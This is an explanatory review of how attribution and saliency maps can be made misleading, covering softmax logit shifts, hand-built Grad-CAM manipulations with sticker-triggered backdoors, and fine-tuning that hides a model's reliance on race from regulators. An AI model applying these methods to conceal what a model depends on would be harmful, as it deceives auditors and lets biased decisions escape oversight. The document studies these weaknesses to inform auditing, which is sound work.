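# How the design of a neural network can make saliency and attribution explanations misleading

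## What is an attribution map, and what does it mean to manipulate one through the network?

A trained neural network makes predictions using a very large number of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights alone why it made a particular prediction. People therefore apply a separate method after training to explain the network's predictions, and researchers call the result a post-hoc explanation. The most common kind gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a score, called an attribution, that is meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. The attributions for one input form an attribution map. For images, software draws the map as a heatmap over the picture, and many papers call it a saliency map. Developers and regulators use these maps to check what a network's predictions depend on. Since 2017, researchers have found ways to build or train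 networks whose maps are misleading while their predictions stay almost unchanged.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, gave an example of why somebody might manipulate a network's attribution maps. A company wants to deploy a system that predicts people's income, and a regulator has to decide whether it is accurate and fair. The regulator can measure accuracy on a set of test cases. Fairness is harder to check, because the regulator must find out whether the network uses a feature such as race, and would probably use an attribution map to do so. If the developer discovers that the network does use race, he could hide this instead of fixing it, by training the network a little further with an added objective that favours maps in which race hardly appears. Heo and colleagues tried this on Adult income, a public data set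 for income prediction. The original network's map gave high importance to race and sex. After the extra training, the map gave almost no importance to either, and the network's accuracy was essentially the same.

They add that the regulator then cannot detect the bias without the original model or the training data, which companies rarely disclose. This holds for a regulator who has only the maps, but it is too strong for one who can run the model, who could at least change the race entry and see whether the output changes.

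### Methods that use the inside of the network

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Below, $f(x)$ is the logit of the class being explained, and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are the parts of the input $x$.

The simplest attribution is the **gradient**,

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the score rises when one increases $x_i$ by a tiny amount and leaves everything else alone. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to compute a saliency map for a given image and class. Many implementations drop the sign and keep only the size.

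A gradient is a slope, and a steep slope matters little if the feature itself is close to zero. **Gradient times input** therefore multiplies the two:

$$a_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Suppose an income model is $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$, where $x_1$ is years of schooling beyond the minimum and $x_2$ is 1 for members of some racial group and 0 for everybody else. An applicant from the group with two extra years of schooling has $x = (2, 1)$ and a score of $6 - 2 + 1 = 5$. The gradient is $(3, -2)$ for every applicant, but gradient times input depends on the applicant. Here it is $(6, -2)$, so schooling added six points and race subtracted two, and the constant 1 brings the score to 5. For an applicant outside the group with the same schooling, the attributions are $(6, 0)$ and the score is 7. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) observe in *Explanations can be manipulated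 and geometry is to blame* that gradient times input gives the exact contribution of each feature in a linear model.

Neural networks are not linear, and there the slope at a single point can be a poor guide. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The ReLU, the commonest building block of image networks, returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. So $f$ climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, and both methods above give the variable no credit at all, although without it the score would have been 0 instead of 1. Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, adds up the slopes on the way to the input:

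$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the feature. For pictures it is often a black image. In the one-variable network, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which is correct. In general, the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions for the income model are again $(6, -2)$.

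Gradient maps of deep networks also look noisy. **SmoothGrad**, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to the image many times over and averages the resulting gradients:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

$N$ is typically between 10 and 50. As $N$ grows, this average converges to the gradient of a blurred version of the network, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods. This does not hold for versions that average absolute values.

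**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, takes another route. It starts from the score at the output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it arrives at the input. In its basic form unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j ,$$

where $x_i$ is now the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to unit $j$ in the next layer. If unit $j$ holds a relevance of 8, and one unit below has fed it 3 and another 1, then the two get back 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Practitioners modify the rule, for instance by counting only positive weights or by adding a small constant to a denominator that might come close to zero, and often apply different rules to different layers. One peculiarity matters for manipulation. The gradient depends only on the function that the network computes, whereas LRP depends on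 the wiring too: Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that agree on every possible input and still receive different attributions.

**Grad-CAM** is for convolutional networks, the classic architecture for images, in which each layer slides small filters across the picture. The grid of activations that one filter produces is a feature map. Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, weights each by its average gradient, and adds them up:

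$$L_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}},$$

where $u, v$ are positions in the grid and $Z$ is their number. The ReLU throws away the places that speak against the class. Since the last layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels, one has to enlarge the result, and it shows regions rather than fine detail. The scores do not add up to the logit.

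### Methods that only query the model

LIME and SHAP need no access to weights or gradients. They run the model on altered versions of the input and record the outputs, so they work on any model and are popular for tabular data.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It switches random parts of the input off, collects the model's answers, and fits a simple model $g$, usually a linear one with few terms, that imitates the answers near the input:

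$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The vector $z$ records which parts of the input are on, $x_z$ is the altered input, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to altered inputs close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated models. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows the Shapley value from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players:

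$$a_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ have their real values and the others have reference values. The formula averages what feature $i$ contributes to the output over every order in which the features could be added. For $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with a reference of zeros, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each averages one half. The exact sum needs $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is impractical for more than about twenty features, so KernelSHAP, the usual version for arbitrary models, estimates it from a sample of subsets.

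Both methods are general, but they query the model on strange inputs. Replacing some of a person's entries with reference values may produce a person who could not exist, such as a five-year-old with a doctorate. Such inputs are off-manifold, meaning they lie outside the data manifold, the low-dimensional region of input space where real data lie. Training does little to constrain the model's behavior on them.

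### When is a map wrong?

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. It differs from plausibility, the degree to which the explanation agrees with what a person would have pointed to. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a heatmap on the hull is plausible but unfaithful, because a faithful one would highlight the water. Sarpong and Commey warn that some common scores do not separate the two, such as the share of a heatmap that falls inside a box a person has drawn around the object.

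By this definition, the new map in the income scenario is deceptive only if the network still depends on race after the extra training. If that training had removed the dependence, the map would be correct. Researchers have no true attributions to compare a map against, so they use indirect evidence, mainly the perturbation test, in which they alter the inputs that the map ranks highest and measure how far the score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues had already recognized that the altered image may look like nothing in the training data, and that the score may drop for that reason alone.

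An attribution map can mislead even when it contains no arithmetical error. The gradient of a manipulated network is still correct, but readers go wrong when they infer that the network does not use a feature because the score is locally flat in that feature.

### Input, network or explainer

An attribution map is computed from an input, a network, and an explanation method with its settings. Someone who wants a misleading map can manipulate any of these.

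The most studied form of manipulation changes the input. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) credits the first such attack to *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019). That attack changes an image in many tiny steps, each in the direction that alters the map most, while keeping the predicted class the same. Dombrowski and colleagues instead chose a target map and searched for a small change to the image that would bring the map close to it while keeping the network's output nearly constant. This worked on six explanation methods, and one of their pictures has a heatmap that spells out "this explanation was manipulated". More recently, *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) attacked CLIP, a family of networks that match images with text, and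 moved the heatmaps with a maximum change in predicted probability of 0.004 or less. The maps moved more on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, than on the captioned photographs of Flickr30k. On a scale where 1 means that the most highlighted regions before and after coincide, the overlap was between 0.45 and 0.55 on ImageNet and between 0.73 and 0.87 on Flickr30k, where most of the highlighted area stayed in place. In all this work the network is unchanged, and the attacker must alter each input separately.

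When someone manipulates attribution maps through the network, the inputs are genuine and the explanation method runs as intended, but that person has chosen the weights, architecture or training so that the maps mislead. Baniecki and Biecek formally define a manipulated model as one that, for every input in the data, gives a prediction close to the original network's but an explanation that is not close. Unlike a change to a single input, one intervention by someone with access to the weights can affect the maps of people whose data the manipulator has never held. An outsider can submit a doctored photograph, but a doctored network comes from the developer or a supplier, the party that an auditor (anyone outside the developer who uses explanations to check a model) is supposed to check. The two forms of manipulation can occur together, as when a network gives false maps only for inputs that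 carry a hidden trigger.

Someone can also manipulate an attribution map by adjusting the explainer, leaving the input and network unchanged. Integrated gradients and SHAP both compare the input with a reference, so the choice of reference affects the attributions. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of $(0,0)$ give each feature one half, while a baseline of $(1,0)$ gives everything to the second. Both results are correct answers to different questions. In the income model, a dishonest developer could exploit this by comparing the applicant $(2,1)$ with a reference person from the same racial group, $(0,1)$. The attributions become $(6, 0)$, so race gets no attribution even though the model still subtracts two points for it. With SHAP, a biased sample of reference data can have a similar effect. This manipulation is easier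 to defend against than the others because an auditor can insist on choosing the reference.

The earliest result in this line falls between the categories. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted the first layer's bias, the constant term in its sums, to cancel the addition. Nothing after that layer changed, yet some attribution methods gave a different map. The same can be done to the income model. Suppose we recode the race column so that members of the group have 0 and all others have −1, and lower the model's constant from 1 to −1. Every score is the same as before, and the applicant still gets $6 - 0 - 1 = 5$. The gradient for race is still −2, but gradient times input now gives race an attribution of zero for every member of the group, even though belonging to the group still lowers their scores by two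 points.

Kindermans and colleagues were testing the methods, and they changed the network only to offset a change to the data. Researchers began to study deliberate manipulation of the network as a problem in its own right in 2019. That year, Heo and colleagues retrained existing image classifiers to give false maps, and Viering and colleagues altered the weights of a convolutional network so that its Grad-CAM maps no longer reflected its decisions.

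## Can a network be built by hand so that its attribution map shows a chosen picture?

Yes, and for some methods the constant shift of Kindermans and colleagues is already enough. They tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and subtracted 1 from every pixel. A unit in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$, so its bias can absorb any fixed picture $m$ that one adds to all inputs:

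$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b .$$

Here $m$ is −1 everywhere, and both networks classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the two networks' explanations should then also match, a requirement they call input invariance.

Plain gradients gave the same map for both networks, because the shift does not change the slopes. So did guided backpropagation, a gradient variant that passes only positive signals back through the layers, and PatternNet, which estimates from the data the patterns that excite each unit. Gradient times input, basic LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros all gave different maps for the two networks. SmoothGrad gave matching maps only when the method it averaged did.

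Gradient times input goes wrong here as it did with the recoded race column, because the white strokes now have the value 0 and get no attribution, while the black background gets some. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros compare the digit with a black picture in one network and a white picture in the other. When Kindermans and colleagues used the darkest pixel value in the data as the baseline, the two networks' maps matched again.

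They then chose a less convenient shift. Instead of subtracting the same number everywhere they added a checkerboard to every image and cancelled it in the biases as before. Now no uniform baseline helps, because the difference between the input and the baseline contains the checkerboard, and it duly appeared in the maps. The shift can also produce a picture chosen in advance. Suppose one wants gradient times input to give the map $s$ for a particular image $x$. The gradient is the same in both networks, so it is enough to solve

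$$(x + m)\,\nabla f(x) = s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = \frac{s}{\nabla f(x)} - x$$

pixel by pixel. Kindermans and colleagues took a hand-drawn cat for $s$ and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3, so that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, from LRP and from integrated gradients with either a zero or a black baseline. Of the attribution methods they tried, only PatternAttribution, which works out its reference from how the data vary, was unaffected.

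As an attack, this has obvious weaknesses. The cat is in the inputs as well as the maps, so an auditor who looks at the data as the network receives them will find it. Subtracting the average image before computing attributions would remove it. A person would also notice a cat in the explanation of a digit. Kindermans and colleagues point out that this check would be harder with sound or text.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

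The softmax function makes it possible to leave the data alone. If one adds the same quantity $g(x)$ to all the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of a network, it factors out and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{z_c}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The quantity added to the logits can be any function $g$ of the input, not just a constant, as long as it is the same for every class. Adding it leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input but changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla z_c$ to $\nabla z_c + \nabla g$.

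Suppose a network sorts applicants into high and low income with logits $z_{\text{high}} = 2x_1$ and $z_{\text{low}} = x_2$. It does not use a third feature, $x_3$, which is 1 if the application came on paper. For an applicant with $x = (1,1,1)$, the logits are $(2, 1)$ and the probability of a high income is $e^2/(e^2 + e) \approx 0.73$. Adding $50x_3$ to both logits makes them $(52, 51)$ but does not change the probability for this or any other applicant. The gradient of the high-income logit, however, changes from $(2, 0, 0)$ to $(2, 0, 50)$. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros also give $(2, 0, 50)$, so they attribute 50 of the logit's 52 points to an irrelevant feature. The attributions still add up to the logit, so a completeness check would not detect the problem.

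A developer can also use the trick to hide a feature's influence. Let the income model from the previous section, $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$, be the logit for a high income, where $x_2$ marks membership of a racial group, and let the logit for a low income be 0. Adding $2x_2$ to both makes the high-income logit $3x_1 + 1$, so its attribution for race is exactly zero for every applicant and every method described above that works on this logit. The network still discriminates as before, because the low-income logit is now $2x_2$. An auditor who also checked the map for the low-income class would see the influence of race.

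Let $t$ be a fixed picture and $c$ a class. Adding $g(x) = t \cdot x - z_c(x)$ to every logit turns the logit of class $c$ into $t \cdot x$. The gradient of that logit is then exactly $t$ for every image, and the network's output probabilities don't change.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, made the general point and concluded that a single logit and its gradient are "meaningless on their own". They also noted that the gradient maps of ordinary networks often look sensible, although nothing in the softmax requires it. To explain this, they suggested that the logits can be read as an implicit model of what the images of each class look like, with $e^{z_c(x)}$ proportional to the probability of the image $x$ among images of class $c$. Adding $g$ changes this implicit model but not the classifier. Maps would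 look sensible when the implicit model happens to be good.

To test this, they trained a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, with an added penalty that either improved the implicit model or spoiled it. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradient ranked lowest and measured how well accuracy held up. The network with the improved implicit model did best and the one with the spoiled model did worst, although on intact images the improved network was the least accurate (72.2%, against 74.9% for the spoiled network and 78.0% for the ordinary one). A more accurate network can evidently have less informative gradients. The experiment supports the explanation only indirectly, because a simple penalty on large gradients helped about as much.

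In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), Lerma and Lucas altered VGG19, a full-sized convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top left position of its last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to all 1,000 logits. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then lit up the top left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the probabilities stayed the same. The change required no training, and further training would not undo it, because the loss does not depend on the added term. The evidence is a few pictures, but the algebra holds for every image.

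Computing the map from the probability instead of the logit removes the problem. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), the same two researchers give the derivative for an input or activation $x$:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_i (\delta_{ci} - p_i)\, \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x},$$

where $\delta_{ci}$ is 1 if $i = c$ and 0 otherwise. The factors $\delta_{ci} - p_i$ sum to zero, so anything common to all the logits drops out. For the applicant above, the gradient of the probability is about $(0.39, -0.20, 0)$ before and after the change.

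The gradient of the probability shrinks toward zero as the probability approaches 1. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows a photograph of an axolotl that a network classifies with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM on the probability fails to highlight the animal. Cai instead explains the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability, which works on the axolotl, but the logit reintroduces the common term. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, explain the difference between one logit and the others, where the common term cancels. The original Grad-CAM uses logits and some software uses probabilities, so a user has to find out which one a given heatmap shows.

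A gradient that the common term cannot change can still be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that one can add a tiny, very fast ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 100{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by up to 100. Integrated gradients, computed with enough steps, would barely change, because the ripple's rises and falls cancel along the path to the input.

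### Outweighing the other feature maps in Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM averages the gradients of a feature map into a single weight. This is a weakness in itself, because later layers may use one part of the map and not another. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) traced misleading heatmaps to this averaging and proposed HiResCAM, which instead multiplies each activation by its own gradient.

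Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that makes the fault easy to measure. They set to zero the weights that connect the lower rows of the last feature maps to the next layer, and kept them at zero throughout training, so the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows cannot affect the output. The network still had the right answer among its top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 90.4% without this change. They tested it on images with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind at the bottom. Grad-CAM placed about 22% of its heatmap's strength in those 54 rows, while HiResCAM placed none there. But HiResCAM marks too little of the image, leaving 61% blank when only 24% has no influence on the output.

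*How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (Viering, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to make Grad-CAM maps show a chosen picture. The blocked network's maps are also wrong, but nobody chose what they show. The method adds one feature map to the last convolutional layer, puts the desired picture in it, and makes both its activations and its weight far larger than those of all the other maps. The sum that Grad-CAM computes then consists almost entirely of the added map. The paper presents four versions of the network, each with a different way to keep the added map from disturbing the predictions. All four start from VGG-16, which is closely related to VGG19 and has 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 positions in its last convolutional layer.

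**A constant map.** The added filter has weights of zero and a bias of 100, so its feature map is 100 everywhere for every image. Pooling reduces the map to 7 × 7 = 49 positions, each still at 100. Every unit in the next layer receives all of these with a weight of 100, which adds

$$100 \times 100 \times 49 = 490{,}000$$

to its sum. Viering and colleagues therefore subtract 490,000 from the unit's bias, and the unit is back where it started. Nothing further on changes.

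The subtraction does not affect the gradient, however, because the derivative of a constant is zero. The weight of 100 does affect it, since a small rise in the added map would change the scores a lot. No image can change that map, but Grad-CAM still multiplies its large gradient by its large activation. Suppose the ordinary feature maps contribute between 0 and 5 at each position and the added one contributes 1,000 everywhere. After the usual scaling, which divides by the largest value, the heatmap runs from 0.995 to 1 and looks flat. The gradient has to be positive as well as large, because Grad-CAM's ReLU would otherwise set the whole map to zero. Viering and colleagues drew the maps for the class with the highest probability, and the close match they obtained shows that the gradient was almost always positive for that class.

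A filter with zero weights can produce only a constant, so showing a picture requires an extra step that adds the picture to the feature map. One such network uses a smiley of 14 × 14 pixels with weights of 10. The smiley is the same for every input image, so its total effect on the next layer is again a known number that can be subtracted in the bias.

**A map that depends on the input.** An identical heatmap for every photograph would soon arouse suspicion. Viering and colleagues therefore let a small convolutional network with random weights process the image, multiplied its output by ten million and placed it in the added feature map. The result varies from image to image and looks more like a real heatmap, although it has nothing to do with the decision. Since no fixed bias can cancel something that varies, they cut the connection from the added map to the next layer. In its place they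 put a branch that runs directly to the logits and adds to each of them the same number

$$G = \epsilon \cdot \Big( c_G \sum_{u,v} A^{\text{new}}_{uv} \bmod 1 \Big), \qquad \epsilon = 0.01,\quad c_G = 10{,}000 .$$

Here $A^{\text{new}}$ is the added feature map, and "mod 1" keeps only what comes after the decimal point. So $G$ is a sawtooth version of the ripple described above. It stays below 0.01, but it repeatedly climbs with a slope of $0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$ and drops back to zero.

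Because every logit receives the same $G$, this is also a case of the softmax shift. The probabilities would stay the same even if $G$ were huge, so the sawtooth is needed only to keep the raw scores close to their old values. Grad-CAM computed from the probability would give the added map a weight of zero and return the original heatmap. That defence does not work against the constant map and the smiley, which act on the layer before and affect the classes differently. HiResCAM would not help against the sawtooth, whose slope is the same at all positions, so averaging the gradients makes no difference.

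**A map that changes only when a sticker is present.** This version uses the same branch but replaces the random network with a detector for a specific smiley sticker. If the image does not contain the sticker, the detector outputs zero, so the added feature map contributes nothing despite its large weight, and Grad-CAM returns the same heatmap as for the original network. If the image contains the sticker, the added map has very large values at that spot and the heatmap highlights the sticker. An auditor without an image containing the sticker could look at any number of heatmaps without finding this backdoor in the explanation.

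Viering and colleagues tested all four on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. For the sticker version, they also made a copy of the images with three smileys placed at random in each. The table gives the accuracy, the change in the logits, and the distance between the map they wanted and the map Grad-CAM produced, with both maps scaled to a maximum of 1.

| Network | Images | Accuracy | Change in logits | Distance from target map |
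|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 0.71592 | – | – |
| Constant map | ordinary | 0.71594 | 0.01713 | 0.00513 |
| Smiley | ordinary | 0.71594 | 0.00454 | 0.01079 |
| Input-dependent map | ordinary | 0.71592 | 0.00000 | 0.05932 |
| Sticker | ordinary | 0.71592 | 0.00000 | 0.00000 |
| Original | with stickers | 0.69048 | – | – |
| Sticker | with stickers | 0.69048 | 0.00000 | 0.00006 |

The stickers lower accuracy because they cover parts of the photographs, but they lower the original network's accuracy by exactly as much. For the constant map and the smiley, the difference between 0.71592 and 0.71594 is one photograph in 50,000. In theory there should be no difference, and Viering and colleagues attribute it to rounding.

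The change of 0.017 in the logits is consistent with rounding error. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so it rounds larger numbers more coarsely. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 490,000 are 1/32 apart. If a unit's sum is 3.14159 and the added map contributes 490,000, the computer stores 490,003.14159 as 490,003.15625. Subtracting 490,000 then leaves 3.15625, an error of about 0.015. The paper attributes the error to a 16-bit format, but that cannot be the full explanation, because the largest number that format can hold is 65,504. The smiley needs smaller weights, and its error is smaller too.

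Rounding probably also explains why the input-dependent version shows no change in the logits, although the sawtooth should change them by up to 0.01. The sum inside the sawtooth is normally so large that a 32-bit number has no digits left after the decimal point, so the remainder is always zero. The software still computes a slope of 100 from the formula. If this explanation is right, the heatmap is based on the slope of a function whose computed value is constant.

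### How easy is it to spot?

The main weakness, which Viering and colleagues acknowledge, is that all four versions need extra parts. Anyone who reads the code or draws a diagram of the network may notice a 513th filter or a branch that bypasses several layers. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) raises the same objection to add-on modules in the related field of feature visualization, where researchers generate images that excite a chosen unit to find out what it responds to. The objection is weaker when the auditor receives only heatmaps and predictions, or can query the network but not inspect its internals.

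The extra parts are also not necessary. In 2019, Viering and colleagues expected that one could hide the manipulation within the original architecture, because trained networks contain many weights they can do without, but they left this for later work. The corner trick of Lerma and Lucas could be hidden this way in VGG19, which has two layers of 4,096 units between its last pooling layer and the logits. One can overwrite a unit in the first layer so that it sums the corner activations, overwrite a unit in the second so that it copies the sum, and connect that second unit to all 1,000 logits with equal weight. The activations are never negative, so the ReLUs leave the sum unchanged. The architecture is still that of an ordinary VGG19, and the network loses only what the two overwritten units used to contribute, which is presumably very little. An auditor would have to examine the weights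 and notice that one unit raises all the logits equally.

Viering and colleagues also insist that Grad-CAM is "not 'broken'". It has proved useful on normally trained networks, and its inventors did not design it for networks built to defeat it. But the altered networks are valid classifiers that make almost the same predictions as the original, and Viering and colleagues think they should have valid explanations too. They appeal to the principle of implementation invariance, which holds that networks with identical outputs should get identical attributions. More worryingly, they say that Grad-CAM depends on assumptions about weights and architecture that nobody has written down. Until those assumptions are known, we can't rule out that ordinary training will violate them by accident.

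## Can a network be trained to give false attribution maps and keep its accuracy?

Heo and colleagues produced false maps without the extra parts that Viering and colleagues needed. They trained ordinary image classifiers a little further, which left the layers and the number of weights unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. The method worked in most of the cases they tried, but how well it worked depended heavily on the network and the explanation method.

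### Putting the map into the training objective

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are. Heo and colleagues added a second term to it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_F(w, w_0).$$

$\mathcal{L}_C$ is the usual classification loss, $w$ are the weights and $w_0$ are the original network's weights. $\mathcal{L}_F$ is a penalty that shrinks as the maps get closer to what the manipulator wants, and $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts relative to $\mathcal{L}_C$.

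This is possible because an attribution map is computed from the network's weights, so training can change it. In the income model $3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$, the gradient for race is the weight $-2$. A penalty on its size would push it toward zero, but because the model is linear, the predictions would change too. In a deep network, many settings of the weights give almost the same predictions but very different maps, and the penalty favors the settings with the desired map.

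Heo and colleagues used three penalties to make the maps uninformative, which they call passive fooling. The simplest fixes a location. They drew a mask $m$ with ones in a frame around the edge of the image and zeros in the middle, and penalized the squared distance between the map $h$ and the mask, averaged over the $d$ positions of the map:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h(w) - m \rVert^2 .$$

The top-k penalty adds up the size of the new attributions at the k% of positions ranked highest in the original network's map. Training therefore moves importance away from those positions without specifying where it should go.

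The third penalty concerns the map's centre of mass, the average position weighted by attribution. If positions 1 to 5 have attributions $(0, 1, 3, 0, 0)$, the centre is at $(2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 3)/4 = 2.75$. If they have attributions $(0, 0, 0, 1, 3)$, it is at 4.75. The penalty is minus the distance between the old centre and the new one, so training moves the new centre away from the old one.

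Active fooling makes the maps point to the wrong object. Heo and colleagues chose two classes, African elephant and firetruck, and penalized the distance between the new map for each class and the old map for the other. The images for this had to contain both classes, so they pasted four photographs, two of each class, into a two-by-two block, and varied the arrangement so the network couldn't memorize positions. They made 1,300 of these images and kept 200 for testing. They computed the classification loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and they call this use of separate images the key to keeping accuracy.

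They applied the method to VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, and computed the penalty on either Grad-CAM or LRP maps. They took the LRP maps at the last convolutional layers instead of at the pixels because the maps were easier to manipulate there.

### How often the maps came out false

To count successes, Heo and colleagues defined a fooling success rate, the share of test images whose new map passes a threshold. They chose the thresholds themselves, by watching the maps change during training and noting the value at which they looked fooled:

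- For the fixed location, the squared distance from the frame has to be at most 0.2.
- For top-k, the penalty computed on the single image has to be at most 0.3.
- For the centre of mass, the centre has to move by at least a tenth of the image's diagonal.
- For active fooling, the new map's rank correlation with the other class's old map has to exceed its correlation with its own old map by at least 0.5.

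These thresholds aren't equally strict. The frame covers 24/49 of the image, so a map with the same value $v$ everywhere has a squared distance of $\tfrac{24}{49}(1-v)^2 + \tfrac{25}{49}v^2$ from the mask, which is never below 0.2499. A flat map therefore fails, and a map passes only if it favours the frame. The centre-of-mass threshold is much easier to meet. On an image 224 pixels wide, a tenth of the diagonal is 32 pixels, and a heatmap that has moved that far may still lie mostly on the object. A NeurIPS reviewer of Heo and colleagues' paper would have preferred a direct comparison of the maps before and after the manipulation, for instance by rank correlation.

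The table gives the success rates, in percent, when the penalty and the test used the same explanation method. The rates come from 10,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images that were not used in training.

| Penalty | Map | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed location | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 97.3 | 81.8 |
| Fixed location | LRP | 87.5 | 83.2 | 26.6 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
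| Top-k | LRP | 96.3 | 61.5 | 53.8 |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| Centre of mass | LRP | 99.9 | 63.3 | 51.9 |

Grad-CAM gave way in all three networks. LRP was about as easy to manipulate in VGG19 but noticeably harder in the other two.

Swapping the maps of two classes was much less reliable. With LRP, the swap worked for 94.5% of elephant maps and 95.0% of firetruck maps in VGG19, 34.0% and 31.5% in ResNet50, and none in DenseNet121. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 1.0% and 70.0% in VGG19, 76.0% and 87.5% in ResNet50, and 4.0% and 0.0% in DenseNet121. Heo and colleagues think that more complex networks may be harder to manipulate in this way, and also that their threshold was too strict for DenseNet121, where some maps did spread over both objects. Three networks are too few to establish a pattern. The test images were also artificial and covered only one pair of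 classes, so it is uncertain whether a swap would work as well on two objects in one real scene, as the same review points out.

### What the manipulation cost

Heo and colleagues report that the manipulation lowers Top-1 accuracy by about 2 points and Top-5 accuracy by about 1 point. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first guess is correct, and Top-5 accuracy is the share for which one of its first five guesses is correct. Their Top-1 figure is a fair average, since the mean loss across the 24 manipulated networks was 1.6 points. The largest loss was 3.1 points, when ResNet50 fell from 76.1% to 73.0% after it was trained to make its LRP maps highlight the frame of the image. That is about 1,550 more mistakes on the 50,000 validation images, whereas the hand-built networks of Viering and colleagues differed from the original by at most one photograph. An auditor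 would hardly notice either difference, because the auditor doesn't have the original network and 73% is a plausible accuracy for a ResNet50.

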